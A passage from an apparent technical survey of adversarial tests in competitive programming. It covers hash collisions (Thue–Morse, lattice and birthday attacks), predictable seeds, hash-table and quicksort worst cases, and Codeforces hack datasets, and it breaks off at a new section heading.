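When a result is too large for an unsigned 64-bit integer, the processor keeps only its remainder modulo 2^64. A contestant can therefore use 2^64 as the modulus without writing a remainder operation, which makes the program faster. This modulus is about 18 billion times larger than 10^9 + 7, so it looks much safer.

A single pair of strings breaks this hash for every odd base. It comes from the Thue–Morse sequence, which starts with A and grows by appending a copy of itself with A and B exchanged:

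A, AB, ABBA, ABBABAAB, …

After k steps the string has 2^k letters. Its complement is the same string with A and B exchanged, so the two differ in every position.

Let Dₖ be the difference between their hashes before the program takes the remainder. The second half of each string is the complement of its first half, so Dₖ = (a^(2^(k−1)) − 1)·Dₖ₋₁. Repeating this step down to a single letter gives, apart from the sign,

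Dₖ = (a − 1)(a² − 1)(a⁴ − 1)…(a^(2^(k−1)) − 1).

The strings collide if this product is a multiple of 2^64, so it remains to count how often 2 divides each factor when a is odd:

- a − 1 is even, which gives at least one 2.
- a² − 1 equals (a − 1)(a + 1). These are neighbouring even numbers, one of which is a multiple of 4, so the factor contains at least three 2s.
- Each later factor is the previous one multiplied by another even number. For example, a⁴ − 1 = (a² − 1)(a² + 1). It therefore contains at least one more 2 than the factor before it.

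For any odd base, the ten factors together contain at least 1 + 3 + 4 + … + 11 = 64 twos, so the string of 2^10 = 1,024 letters and its complement always collide. With 512 letters, only 53 twos are guaranteed, and base 3 gives exactly 53, so the shorter pair doesn't collide for that base. Even bases are worse because a^64 is a multiple of 2^64, so only the last 64 letters affect the hash.

Zlobober (2012), in *Anti-hash test*, tried the sequence on a program by Petr Mitrichev, one of the winners of Codeforces Beta Round 7. The task gives every beginning of a string a score, which is 0 if the beginning isn't a palindrome (the same read backwards) and otherwise one more than the score of its first half. For the first 2,048 letters of the sequence, the correct total is 6, because only the beginnings of length 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 are palindromes, with a score of 1 each. Mitrichev's program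 printed 8. Reversing the whole string gives its complement, which has the same hash, so the program counted the string as a palindrome and added a score of 2. With about a million letters, the program printed 2055 instead of 11.

Some contestants try to fix the method by also comparing a few letters at random positions. This works against the plain Thue–Morse pair, since every letter differs. Pachocki and Radoszewski point out that the attacker can make the differences rarer by inserting long runs of a single letter into both strings. If 99 copies of that letter follow each original one, a becomes a^100 in the formula, which is still odd, so the strings still collide. They now have 102,400 letters and differ in only one position in a hundred, so a check of five random positions misses the difference 95 per cent of the time.

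A commenter under Zlobober's post proposed replacing the base with a 2×2 matrix to keep the fast overflow arithmetic. Another commenter later broke this with a pair of 6,144-letter strings that have the Thue–Morse pattern in every third position. The cube of the proposed matrix is the identity matrix modulo 2, so the cube behaves like an odd number in the argument above. Larger matrices need longer strings but fail for the same reason. The discussion ended with the advice to use large primes instead.

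### A known base and a known prime

The Thue–Morse argument depends on every factor being even and has no counterpart for a large prime modulus. In *Analysis of polynomial hashing*, purplesyringa (2022) looked for similar constructions and found that for primes above 3 they either stop working or need more letters than the alphabet has. For a prime modulus, the attacker therefore has to read the base and modulus from the target's code and search for a collision under them.

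For a modulus p near 10^9, random search is enough to find a collision. The attacker generates random strings of equal length, stores their hashes and stops when two different strings have the same hash. Among k strings there are about k²/2 pairs, and each pair collides with probability 1/p, so the chance of finding no collision is about e^(−k²/2p). This chance falls to one half at k = √(2 ln 2 · p), or about 1.18√p, an effect known as the birthday paradox. For 10^9 + 7 this is about 37,000 strings, which a computer can hash in a fraction of a second. Strings of about six characters were enough in *On the mathematics behind rolling hashes and anti-hash tests* (dacin21, 2018).

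Many contestants compute two hashes with different primes and treat strings as equal only if both hashes agree. There are then about 10^18 possible pairs of hashes, and a direct birthday search would need more than a billion strings and about 9.5 gigabytes of memory. dacin21 describes a way round this, found in a library by the user ifsmirnov, which breaks the hashes one after the other:

1. Find two strings S and T that collide under the first hash.
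2. Treat S and T as the letters of a new alphabet and build random strings from them. All strings with the same number of blocks still have the same first hash.
3. Search among these strings for two that also collide under the second hash.

Twenty blocks allow about a million different strings, which is plenty for the second search. If S and T have six letters each, the final strings have 120 letters. The attacker hashes perhaps 75,000 strings in total instead of a billion.

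A single prime near 10^18 requires a different attack, which dacin21 calls the tree attack. The attacker computes the powers of the base modulo the prime, sorts them and subtracts neighbours in pairs, which leaves half as many numbers, and much smaller ones. The attacker repeats this until one of the differences is zero. That difference is a sum of powers of the base, each multiplied by 1, −1 or 0, and these multipliers are the letter differences between two colliding strings. For the prime 2^61 − 1, the strings have 2,048 letters. A slower version, which keeps about 100,000 small sums at each step instead of one, found a colliding pair of 128-letter strings in 0.4 seconds.

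### Several known moduli and bases

The most general attack treats the letter differences as a vector in a lattice, which is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of some given vectors. The attacker writes these vectors as the rows of a matrix. For strings of three letters, base 31 and modulus 1,009, the matrix is:

| Row | Contribution to the hash | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter |
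|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 961λ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second letter | 31λ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third letter | λ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Modulus | 1,009λ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the first three rows shows how the hash changes when the letter in the corresponding position increases by one. The last row lets the attacker subtract the modulus as often as needed. Adding the three letter rows 2, 3 and 3 times, respectively, and subtracting the last row twice gives (0, 2, 3, 3). The zero means the hashes of EDE and CAB are equal, and the other three entries are the differences between their letters.

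Every collision corresponds to a combination of rows with a zero in the first column and small numbers in the others. The numbers must be small because two capital letters differ by at most 25. The attacker therefore looks for a short vector in the lattice. The large factor λ makes any vector with a non-zero first entry very long, so the search avoids it.

Finding the shortest vector is hard in general, but a fairly short one is enough. The LLL algorithm, named after Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, repeatedly subtracts multiples of one row from another and swaps neighbouring rows until the rows are short. These operations change the rows but not the lattice, so a row that ends up with a zero in the first column still describes a collision. To turn the rest of that row into strings, the attacker starts with two copies of AAA and raises each letter by the size of its entry, in one copy if the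 entry is positive and in the other if it is negative. The row (0, 2, 3, 3) gives CDD and AAA, which both have the hash 993.

Each additional hash needs one more column for its value and one more row for its modulus. *A tool for hacking rolling hashes with fixed modulos and bases* (Sugar_fan, 2024) gives the general matrix, which has n + L rows and columns for n hashes and strings of length L. Its formula multiplies the first letter by the lowest power of the base, but a commenter says most contestants use the highest, in which case the attacker has to reverse both strings.

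purplesyringa broke ten hashes at once, with ten different primes near 10^9, using strings of only 90 letters. The search took less than two seconds on a slow laptop. Ten such hashes have about 10^90 possible combinations of values, and there are more strings of 64 letters than that, so a collision must exist at length 64 and the algorithm came fairly close to this limit. Adding more fixed hashes is therefore a poor defence, since each one makes the attacker's strings only a little longer. The size of the alphabet matters more. purplesyringa found the attack extremely difficult with fewer than eight letters, and for strings of zeros and ones, the tree attack or the block method is the better choice.

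### What random tests find

Random tests sometimes break a hash by accident, with a probability that depends on the modulus and the number of comparisons the program makes. A program that checks 100,000 given pairs of strings makes 100,000 comparisons. One that counts how many of 100,000 strings are distinct by sorting their hashes relies on no two different strings sharing a hash, which amounts to about 5·10^9 comparisons. The table gives the chance that a single random test makes such a program fail if all the strings are different.

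| Hash | 100,000 given pairs | 100,000 strings, all compared |
|---|---|---|
| One prime near 10^9 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.3% |
| Two primes near 10^9 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 200 million |
| Prime 2^61 − 1 | 1 in 23 trillion | 1 in 460 million |
| Overflow at 2^64 | 1 in 180 trillion | 1 in 3.7 billion |

The calculation assumes that the hashes of random strings behave like random numbers. purplesyringa's experiments support this for strings of more than about log₂ p letters, which is about 30 for a prime p near 10^9.

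If a program compares all the strings with one another, one large random test will almost certainly break a hash that uses a single prime near 10^9, so no targeted test is needed. If the program only compares given pairs, the same hash passes a suite of 100 large random tests 99 per cent of the time, as Zlobober calculated in reply to a reader. Random tests almost never catch the overflow hash in either case. Even when the program compares all the strings, it would take about 11 billion tests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

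tril0713 started a Codeforces thread about a program that counts the substrings of a binary string that stay the same when they are reversed and their zeros and ones are swapped. The program hashed the string with overflow arithmetic, and its answers matched those of a slower but reliable solution on 15,000 random tests. A commenter then posted a five-line generator that printed the first 5,000 digits of the Thue–Morse sequence, and the program failed on that input. The first 1,024 digits of the sequence read the same in both directions, so reversing them and swapping the zeros and ones gives their complement. The complement is a different string with the same hash, so the program wrongly counted those 1,024 digits as a match.

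Even if each of the 15,000 random tests had compared 100,000 different pairs, the chance of even one collision across all the tests would have been about one in 12 billion. tril0713 also wrongly believed the modulus was 2^64 − 1. Random tests could not have revealed this mistake, because code using either modulus would have passed.

### From an unexplained test to a public tool

People used the Thue–Morse test for years before they understood why it worked. Zlobober traced it to a 2003 school contest in St Petersburg. The contest problem later became an exercise at a summer school. Students who submitted hashing solutions, including Zlobober, kept failing test 27 whatever base they chose, and nobody could explain why. The 2012 post explained the failures and asked whether anyone knew of a paper on the subject.

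A reader replied that the tests for *Prefixuffix* at the Polish olympiad contained the same case. One of the people involved answered that they had found it by accident during the olympiad and had submitted a short paper. The paper, by Pachocki and Radoszewski, proves the collision for strings of 2,048 letters and cites Zlobober's post. Both versions of the proof counted only two factors of 2 in a² − 1. dacin21 noticed a third, which halves the string length needed for a collision.

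The attacks on prime moduli became widely available in 2018. dacin21 worked out several of them during the open hacking phase of Codeforces Round 494 but stopped before it ended, so quite a few breakable programs survived. dacin21 published the guide on 5 July, then followed readers' suggestions and added the tree attack three days later and the lattice attack two days after that. Sugar_fan's 2024 tool runs in a web browser and needs only the moduli and bases. *CodeHacker* uses the same matrix without a human attacker. A language model reads the base, the modulus and the letter values from the code, although few of the submissions it examined needed this.

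An old "accepted" verdict is therefore weak evidence that a hashing program is correct. Mitrichev's program passed the official tests of its round, which were written before any explanation of the attack had been published. Accepted verdicts on problems from before 2018 are similarly weak evidence for programs that use fixed primes and bases.

### A base chosen at run time

All the attacks on prime moduli require the attacker to know the base in advance. A program can prevent this by choosing its base at random each time it runs, because the test is already fixed by then.

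For any two different strings of n letters, the difference between their hashes, d₁aⁿ⁻¹ + … + dₙ, is a nonzero polynomial in the base a, with degree at most n − 1. Modulo a prime p, it has at most n − 1 roots, so at most n − 1 of the p possible bases make the strings collide. The probability that the program draws one of them is therefore at most (n − 1)/p. dacin21 credits the argument to a post by the user rng_58.

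For CAB and EDE, the polynomial is 2a² + 3a + 3. Modulo 1,009 its only roots are 31 and 472, so a random base gives a collision with probability 2 in 1,009, which equals the bound. For strings of 100,000 letters, the bound is about one in 10,000 with the prime 10^9 + 7 and one in 23 trillion with 2^61 − 1. The bound holds for every pair of strings, including pairs chosen by an attacker.

The modulus must be prime, because otherwise a polynomial can have far more roots than its degree. The Thue–Morse polynomial for 1,024 letters has degree 1,023, but every odd number is a root modulo 2^64, so choosing the base at random doesn't help against it.

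A program by the contestant MuhammadSawalhy failed in a contest for a less familiar reason, which a million random tests afterwards didn't reveal. The program followed a tutorial that used several random bases and the prime 2^61 − 1. Multiplying numbers of that size needed a compiler feature that wasn't available, so the contestant used 2^30 − 1 instead, which isn't prime because it equals 3·3·7·11·31·151·331. A commenter explained that a^1650 leaves the remainder 1 for every base a that shares no factor with this modulus, which is about half of all bases. For those bases, a string of 1,650 As followed by a B has the same hash as its reverse. dacin21's guide contains a way to multiply modulo 2^61 − 1 without the missing feature, with a loss of about 5 per cent in speed compared with a 30-bit modulus.

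The guides differ on which prime is best. dacin21 suggests 2^31 − 1 as a slight improvement on 10^9 + 7 because it is larger. purplesyringa calls it a bad choice because 2^31 − 2 has many small factors. For example, 99,962 divides 2^31 − 2, so a B followed by 99,962 As collides with its reverse for 99,962 bases modulo 2^31 − 1, or about one in 21,000. Modulo 10^9 + 7, the same pair collides for only two of about a billion bases. The proven bound on collision probability is still weaker for 10^9 + 7, and dacin21 leaves open whether someone could construct an equally damaging pair for it. With 2^61 − 1, even the worst pair of 100,000-letter strings collides too rarely to matter.

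A program that makes many comparisons needs the larger prime, 2^61 − 1, in any case. USACO Guide's *String Hashing*, part of a widely used set of training materials, gives m²n/p as an upper bound on the probability that any two of m different strings of up to n letters share a hash. If m and n are both 100,000, the bound is more than 1 for p = 10^9 + 7, so it guarantees nothing. For p = 2^61 − 1 it is about one in 2,300. A second, independently drawn base reduces the risk much further.

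The Thue–Morse string is the most worthwhile of these tests for the effort. It takes a few lines of code, fits almost any string problem and breaks every overflow hash, whereas random tests break practically none. Tests against fixed primes are worth adding only for constants that many people copy. The bound above supports the CSES guideline against other such tests, because a pair of n-letter strings covers at most n − 1 bases for a given prime, so covering every base for a single prime near 10^9 would take about a billion letters. But the lattice attack can produce one short pair that works against several popular combinations of constants and breaks every program that uses any of them.

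No test written in advance can reliably break a string hash that uses a random base and a prime as large as 2^61 − 1, so a test designer can treat such a program as correct. This protection fails if an attacker can predict the base, and many programs that appear to choose the base at random choose the same one on every run.

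## Breaking randomised programs and library routines

An attacker can replay a program that makes the same random choices on every run and search for an input on which those choices fail. If the choices change from run to run, a given input makes the program fail only some of the time. Other tests exploit a weakness in a library routine or a well-known algorithm, so they don't depend on the contestant's random numbers.

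### Replaying a fixed sequence

Programs usually get random numbers from a formula that turns a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. *Don't use rand()*, a guide for Codeforces users, shows how the old C function rand() works on the site's Windows machines. The function multiplies an internal number by 214,013, adds 2,531,011 and returns 15 bits of the result. If the program sets no seed, the internal number starts at 1, and every run gets 41, 18467, 6334 and so on.

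In Codeforces Round 507, hackers used this against many programs for a problem about a moving train. The train is at one of N stations and can move up to K stations after each question. The program must name the train's exact station within 4,500 questions, each asking whether the train is in a given range. As the Codeforces user neal explained afterwards, the usual solution narrows the range to at most 60 stations, guesses one at random, narrows the range again and repeats. This allows more than 2,000 guesses, each with at least a 1 in 60 chance of success, so the solution should fail less than once in 100 trillion tests.

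That calculation assumes that the train's movements don't depend on the guesses. The simplest hack has two stations and K = 1. If the program guesses with rand() % 2 + 1 and no seed, its first three guesses are 2, 2 and 1, so the attacker puts the train at 1, 1 and 2 and continues in the same way to the last question. The attacker can also predict the guesses if the program uses a constant seed or an unseeded mt19937, the standard modern C++ generator.

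Some contestants think such hacks are unfair. After another round with a randomised intended solution and a huge number of seed hacks, Um_nik asked, "There is no bug in my solution, why should I be hacked?" The program is wrong by the definition used for test suites, because it fails on a legal input. But it will probably fail only on inputs built to break it, so accepting it does less harm than accepting most other wrong programs.

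### Too few possible seeds

Many contestants seed with the current time by calling time(NULL). This value changes only once a second, so an attacker can prepare for every second in which the site might run the hack. neal's version has 11 stations and K = 10, so the train can reach any station in one move. The attacker works out the program's guesses for each of the next ten seconds. At every turn, these guesses cover at most ten stations, and the train moves to one they don't cover. Seeding from a clock that counts much smaller fractions of a second prevents this, because there are far too many possible seeds to prepare for.

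Some programs choose a modulus for string hashing by computing 1,000,000,000 + rand() until the result is prime. On Codeforces, rand() returns at most 32,767, which leaves about 1,600 possible primes. In the comments on *Don't use rand()*, the guide's author suggests finding a collision for each prime and joining them into one string. If the attacker knows the base and each collision takes two strings of about six letters, the joined string has only about 20,000 letters.

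Some tests break a randomised program whatever its seed. A commenter there describes a task with a hidden string of up to 200,000 letters, half of them *a* and half *b*. The program must find an *a* by asking about at most 100 positions. Choosing positions at random almost always works, but a program that picks each one with a single call to rand() never looks beyond the first 32,768. If those letters are all *b*, it fails. The commenter says this mistake caused a good portion of the failed attempts. On Linux, where rand() usually goes up to about two billion, the same test wouldn't break these programs.

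### XOR hashing

XOR compares two binary numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, so a number XORed with itself gives 0. Contestants use this to check whether every value in part of a list occurs an even number of times. The program assigns each value a random 64-bit number and XORs the numbers for all the entries in that part. Equal values cancel in pairs, so the result is 0 if all the counts are even. Otherwise, it is 0 with probability 1 in 2^64.

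An attacker who knows the number assigned to each value can choose values whose numbers have an XOR of zero. For example, suppose the numbers have three bits, and the values 1, 2 and 3 receive 101, 011 and 110. The XOR of all three is 000, so the program would treat the list 1, 2, 3 as if each value occurred an even number of times. Any 65 numbers of 64 bits contain a group whose XOR is zero, and an attacker can find one quickly by solving a system of linear equations.

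xiaruize lost a solution this way despite using random_device, a C++ tool meant to supply unpredictable numbers. The program had passed 40,000 trials on xiaruize's own computer, but on Codeforces it drew the same number every time. A commenter quoted documentation that blames old versions of MinGW-w64, a set of compiler tools for Windows, and dates the fix to GCC 9.2. An attacker could therefore replay this program on one judge but not on another.

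Even an unpredictable seed may not protect a randomised program. Sugar_fan showed in 2026 that one input defeats XOR hashing with mt19937_64, the 64-bit version of the modern generator, for every seed. The generator stores 19,937 bits, and each bit it outputs is the XOR of some of them. The seed changes the values of the stored bits but not which ones are XORed, so an attacker can pick a group of outputs in which every stored bit cancels.

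If x is the initial state, the i-th output is BAⁱx, where A and B are fixed matrices of zeros and ones. Sugar_fan looked for a polynomial p(t) = Σ aᵢtⁱ with p(A) = 0. The XOR of all outputs with aᵢ = 1 is then Bp(A)x, which is 0 for every x. The polynomial has degree 19,937, and the standard Berlekamp–Massey algorithm recovers it from the lowest bits of the first 39,874 outputs. If a program assigns the i-th output to the value i, the test consists of the values with aᵢ = 1, each listed once.

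Dividing each output by 3 avoids the problem because division mixes the bits in a way that XOR doesn't undo. Shuffling the numbers before assigning them also works, and so does using a different generator such as splitmix64. Adding 1 to each output does not work, and Sugar_fan found a test that makes this version fail more than 99 per cent of the time. USACO Guide now warns against using the raw outputs, although Sugar_fan says most people still use them.

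### Programs that fail only some of the time

Even with a properly random seed, a program may have a probability ε of failing on a particular test. This probability is over random seeds for a fixed input, whereas the failure density θ is over random inputs. If the program draws a new seed for each of m tests and ε is the same for all of them, it passes the suite with probability (1 − ε)^m. The table shows this probability for ε = 0.01.

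| Tests | One submission passes | At least one of ten submissions passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81.8% | practically 100% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 99% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 40% |

With 100 tests, two runs of the same program get different verdicts 46 per cent of the time. A contestant who resubmits the program unchanged will probably succeed within a few attempts. A model that writes many such programs in training will also get some rewards by luck. A dataset that stores one verdict for each program may record a verdict that another run would reverse.

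Good randomised programs keep ε small for every possible input. USACO Guide gives the example of finding the largest number that divides at least half of the numbers in a list. The program picks a number from the list at random and tries all of that number's divisors. The answer is among them with probability at least one half, so after S independent picks the chance of missing it is at most 1/2^S. With S = 15 and 50 tests, the program passes at least 99.8 per cent of the time. With S = 5, it might pass only one time in five. A targeted test can bring ε close to 1/2^S but not above it. One test with ε = 0.5 lowers the chance of passing about as much as 69 tests with ε = 0.01.

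Attackers can also succeed by luck. If ε = 0.01, a hack submitted 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In an ordinary round the 50-point penalty for a failed hack discourages this, but uphacks have no such penalty. When MikeMirzayanov announced them, a commenter asked for a limit on failed attempts because some randomised solutions break after 1,000 random tests. A randomised program that has been hacked may therefore pass if it is run again on the same input.

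V--o_o--V objected to neal's advice because a program with a changing seed behaves differently on every run, which makes it inconvenient to debug. For the same reason, a grader's verdict on the program can change between runs. Running the program several times has the same effect as multiplying the number of tests, but it takes more computing time and still leaves some chance of error.

### Keys that collide in a hash table

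C++ programs often store data under numerical keys in an unordered_map, a hash table that divides its keys among numbered buckets. To insert a key, the program computes which bucket it belongs in and compares the key with those already there. If the keys are spread evenly, each insertion takes about one comparison.

In a second guide, neal worked out from the source code how the GCC compiler chooses the bucket. The hash of a whole number is the number itself, and the bucket is the remainder after dividing that hash by the number of buckets. The number of buckets comes from a fixed list of primes. Whenever the keys outnumber the buckets, the table moves to the next prime on the list, which is slightly more than twice as large. djm03178 lists the primes for three compiler settings on Codeforces. For G++17 they include 26,267, then 53,201, 107,897 and 218,971.

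To slow down a program that inserts 200,000 keys, the attacker uses the first 200,000 multiples of 107,897:

1. As long as the table has at most 53,201 buckets, the multiples leave different remainders and spread out normally.
2. Key number 53,202 makes the table grow to 107,897 buckets. Every key is now in bucket 0, and the program has to compare each new key with all the earlier ones.
3. Key number 107,898 makes the table grow to 218,971 buckets. The keys spread out again, and the remaining insertions are fast.

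The second step takes about (107,897² − 53,201²)/2, or 4.4 billion, comparisons. With ordinary keys, all 200,000 insertions together need roughly 200,000. The growth is quadratic, as the same calculation for smaller primes shows:

| Keys are multiples of | Keys inserted | Comparisons | With ordinary keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,267 | 26,267 | 0.26 billion | about 26,000 |
| 53,201 | 53,201 | 1.07 billion | about 53,000 |
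| 107,897 | 107,897 | 4.41 billion | about 108,000 |

The exact number of keys matters. In one of djm03178's experiments with G++20, a program that inserted 20,753 multiples of 42,043 and then repeated one key 100,000 times took 0.002 seconds. With one more multiple, the table grew to 42,043 buckets and the program took 5.096 seconds.

The problem's constraints can also rule out the largest primes. If keys can't exceed 10^9, there are only 9,268 multiples of 107,897, too few to make the table grow to that size. djm03178 instead used 20,753 multiples of 20,753 on G++20 and repeated them in nine cases within one input. The input had fewer than 200,000 keys in total, and the program ran for about 11.7 seconds.

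A test made for one compiler version may not break a program compiled with another. neal gives 126,271 as the prime for GCC 6 and earlier, and the G++20 list has different primes again. Reserving space in advance only changes which prime works. Adding the same random number to every key doesn't help either, because keys that had equal remainders still do. neal recommends adding a number from a precise clock and then scrambling the sum with splitmix64.

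A safe hash function doesn't protect against a flaw in the table's clear() function, which takes time proportional to the number of buckets even when the table is almost empty. djm03178 inserted 200,000 keys and called clear() 100,000 times, which took almost six seconds without any collisions. A commenter said a friend's program had failed this way despite using a safe hash function.

Python's dictionaries have a similar weakness. According to user14767553, the hash of a non-negative integer is its remainder modulo 2^31 − 1 in 32-bit Python and modulo 2^61 − 1 in 64-bit Python. Multiples of 2^31 − 1 make good tests for 32-bit Python when keys can reach 10^18. Because 2^61 − 1 is larger than 10^18, user14767553 uses another method for 64-bit Python. If a position is occupied, the dictionary tries others in a predictable order. The attacker simulates this, generates several candidate keys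 at each step and keeps the one that needs the most attempts. USACO Guide suggests XORing every key with a random number, or using strings as keys because Python randomises their hashes.

### Sorting and shortest paths

Quicksort picks one item as the pivot, moves smaller items to one side and larger ones to the other, then sorts each side the same way. Sorting 200,000 items takes a few million comparisons if the pivots divide the items fairly evenly, but billions if nearly every item is larger than the pivot each time.

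*A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (McIlroy, 1999) describes how to build inputs that make quicksort take quadratic time, without studying the sorting code. The method leaves the items' values undecided at first and replaces the function that compares them. When quicksort compares two undecided items, the function gives one of them the lowest unused value, choosing the likely pivot if it can. Undecided items count as larger than decided ones, so the pivot gets a low value early and almost all the other items end up on its larger side. When the sort finishes, every item has a value, and the attacker can save the list as an ordinary test.

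The attack on Digital Unix's sorting function made each pivot split the list so unevenly that the larger side was only two items shorter than the list itself. Sorting n items therefore took (n − 1) + (n − 3) + … + 1 comparisons, or n²/4, which is 10 billion for 200,000 items. Choosing the median of three items as the pivot didn't reduce this number.

McIlroy's method also works against random pivots, but only while the sort is running. OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c* records 8,388,649 comparisons for random pivots and 4,096 items, about half of n². If the resulting list were saved, it would be harmless on the next run because the program would pick different pivots. *quicksort killer*, a blog post about the method, explains that a saved list works reliably if the sort always takes the same steps. research!rsc's *Killing Quicksort* (2008) notes that most quicksort implementations always take the same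 steps. Introsort, which switches to another method when quicksort goes badly, needed only 151,580 comparisons in OpenBSD's figures.

The Shortest Path Faster Algorithm (SPFA) is a popular shortcut for finding shortest routes in a network, or graph. PEGWiki's *Shortest Path Faster Algorithm* describes a program that keeps a queue of points and checks the connections of each in turn. If it finds a shorter route to a point, it puts that point back in the queue. UNSW's slides *Shortest Paths* say the shortcut is very fast on random graphs but has the same worst case as the older Bellman–Ford algorithm. In a thread started by kpw29, a commenter suggests triggering the worst case with a grid-like graph.

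A simpler graph also works against the plain version. It has a chain of 100,000 points with steps of length 1, and each point also connects to a single hub. The connection from the i-th point to the hub has length 2(100,000 − i), so each further step along the chain shortens the route to the hub by 1. The hub connects to 99,999 other points. SPFA can find a better route to the hub 100,000 times and check all 99,999 connections each time, which is about 10 billion checks in a graph with 300,000 connections. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for networks without negative lengths, checks each connection once. But a variant of SPFA that puts nearby points at the front of the queue passes the test, because it follows the whole chain before it reaches the hub.

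### Which tests break other programs

A test that breaks one program also works against others with the same weakness. The table compares the main kinds of test, along with the Thue–Morse string from the previous section.

| Test | Also breaks |
|---|---|
| Replay of a constant seed | Only programs that use the same numbers in the same way |
| Replay of time(NULL) | The same program, but only during the chosen seconds |
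| Collision for one program's hash constants | Programs with the same constants |
| Thue–Morse string | Any string hash with overflow at 2^64 |
| Sugar_fan's list of values | XOR hashes that use mt19937_64 outputs directly and in order |
| Colliding keys for unordered_map | Programs with the default hash and the same list of primes |
| Saved list against quicksort | Programs that use the same deterministic sort |
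| Graph against SPFA | The plain version and some variants |

TheScrasse describes a hack that belongs in the third row. The target program compared trees using a hash with no random part, and TheScrasse found breaking it harder than solving the original problem. Another contestant's program with different constants would probably pass the test used in that hack. By contrast, __dopamIne reports that on one recent Codeforces problem a program exceeds the time limit with unordered_map but passes with map, which doesn't use hashing.

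A fixed reward dataset needs tests that work on programs they were not written for, because the model writes new programs with their own constants and seeds. Replaying old hacks of randomised programs is nearly useless against these. When Xu and colleagues selected hacks for their benchmark, they left out those that depended on randomness, and they reran the old submissions to remove any that no longer failed. Tests against library routines are worth keeping, but the designer has to build them for the grader's own compiler and check that they slow down a simple program that uses the default settings. Without this check, colliding keys copied from Codeforces may produce a large test that slows nothing down.

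A test generator that reads each new program can find its constant seed, replay its random choices and build an input that breaks it, but this requires a separate search for every program. It can't do this for a seed drawn at run time, although it may recognise raw mt19937_64 outputs and use Sugar_fan's input. It takes less work to look for seeds that the model uses often. If many of its programs seed their random number generator with 42 and use the numbers in the same way, one stored test can break them all.

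## Collecting hacks from contest sites

Test designers can reuse targeted tests that contestants have already written instead of inventing every one. *Codehacks*, by Hort and Moonen, collects 288,617 hacks from Codeforces for 5,578 problems, or about 52 per problem. But the collection leaves out the longest inputs, and for more than 99 per cent of the hacks it lacks the program that the hack broke.

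### What Codeforces makes available

Codeforces has an API through which programs can request its data. In November 2024 Hort and Moonen used it to list all 1,928 contests on the site and the hacking attempts in each, and they found attempts in 1,647 contests. The API supplied the inputs and verdicts but not the problem statements, so they downloaded the statements with a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically. To follow the site's data-sharing guidelines, they give a link to each statement.

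Hort and Moonen couldn't get the hacked programs in the same way, because the submission pages on Codeforces are covered by its robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should not visit. They searched for the programs in Code4Bench, a 2018 dataset of about 3.4 million Codeforces submissions, and found 2,196 of them. Every program in *Codehacks* is therefore from 2018 or earlier.

| Step | Number left | Share of the row above |
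|---|---|---|
| Hacking attempts | 1,002,339 | |
| Successful attempts | 393,382 | 39.2% |
| Successful attempts with a complete input | 288,617 | 73.4% |
| Hacked programs with source code | 2,196 | 0.8% |

Hort and Moonen put the success rate at 42.1 per cent, but their own counts give 39.2 per cent. The higher figure is not a simple misprint, because it agrees with their breakdown of the verdicts:

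| Outcome of the attempt | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| Success: wrong answer | 31.4% |
| Success: time limit exceeded | 9.1% |
| Success: runtime error or memory limit exceeded (by subtraction) | 1.6% |
| No success: the program survived | 39.2% |
| No success: invalid input | 15.4% |
| Other, such as a generator that crashed | 3.2% |

Wrong answers and exceeded time limits alone add up to 40.5 per cent, which is more than is possible given the counts. The gap is almost 29,000 hacks. Either the counts or the shares must be wrong, perhaps because they come from downloads on different days. If the error affects all verdicts equally, about 75 per cent of successful hacks caused a wrong answer, 22 per cent exceeded the time limit and 4 per cent led to another verdict.

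### The missing quarter

The API replaces part of a long input with three dots. The shortened input cannot be run, so Hort and Moonen dropped all 104,765 hacks that contained one, or 27 per cent of the successful hacks.

The dropped inputs were all long, but Hort and Moonen don't report what kinds of attack they were. Many were probably attacks on slow programs, since Hort and Moonen note that exceeding a time limit often takes as many lines of input as the problem allows. Many anti-hash tests are long too. The attack on C++ hash tables in the previous section needs up to 200,000 keys.

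The dropped hacks do not exactly match the time-limit hacks. By the figures above, there were between 85,000 and 91,000 successful time-limit hacks. Even if the API had shortened all of them, at least 14,000 of the dropped hacks must have had another verdict. Some of these probably packed many small cases into one file to cause a wrong answer. Conversely, some attacks on slow programs are short. A program that finds a square root by counting upwards exceeds the time limit on a single large number, and some string hashes collide on two six-letter strings.

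*Codehacks* is therefore a better source of tests for faulty logic than for slow programs. A test suite built from it alone could catch overflow and forgotten special cases but accept many programs that are too slow on worst-case inputs.

### Where contestants find hacks

A hack can exist only if the site's first tests missed a mistake and somebody looked for it. Hort and Moonen note that a problem with a small first test suite may attract many easy hacks, while a problem with a thorough one may have none. After a Division 2 round in December 2024, macaquedev described using a number just below a large power of 4 to break several programs on the easiest problem, including one by a highly rated contestant. The programs used logarithms, which gave the wrong result for that number, and the first tests included no number like it.

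Codeforces rates problem difficulty from 800 to 3500, and Hort and Moonen found more hacks for problems with lower ratings. This finding covers only 57 per cent of the 5,578 problems, because the site gives no rating for the other 2,415. The most common problem type is "implementation", which means carefully carrying out a described procedure, followed by mathematics and greedy algorithms. Hort and Moonen suggest that there may be more easy problems, or that the people who solve them write weaker programs. Another reason is that contestants can hack only programs from their own room during a round. A commenter in a thread by djm03178 had time to hack the two hardest problems but found that nobody in the room had solved either.

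A problem may have many hacks only because its pretests were weak and thousands of people submitted programs, so a high count doesn't show that the problem is unusually easy to get wrong.

Contestants disagree about what most hacks target. In a 2024 thread started by Um_nik, one commenter estimated that 90 per cent of the hacks in open hacking phases attack hash tables or string hashes. Another said that one user runs scripts to make a few thousand such attempts after each Division 3 contest. A third, who hacks during rounds, mostly breaks muddled or obviously slow programs. If the first estimate is even roughly right, a few people with ready-made tools produced many of the recorded hacks, and the API has probably shortened many of their inputs.

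The record also contains many duplicates. Until the site reruns the accepted programs at the end of an open phase, people can hack, one by one, hundreds of programs that share the same mistake. ChaosAngel complained about the extra work this causes for the judging system and suggested rerunning all programs as soon as a hack succeeds.

### Programs written to be hacked

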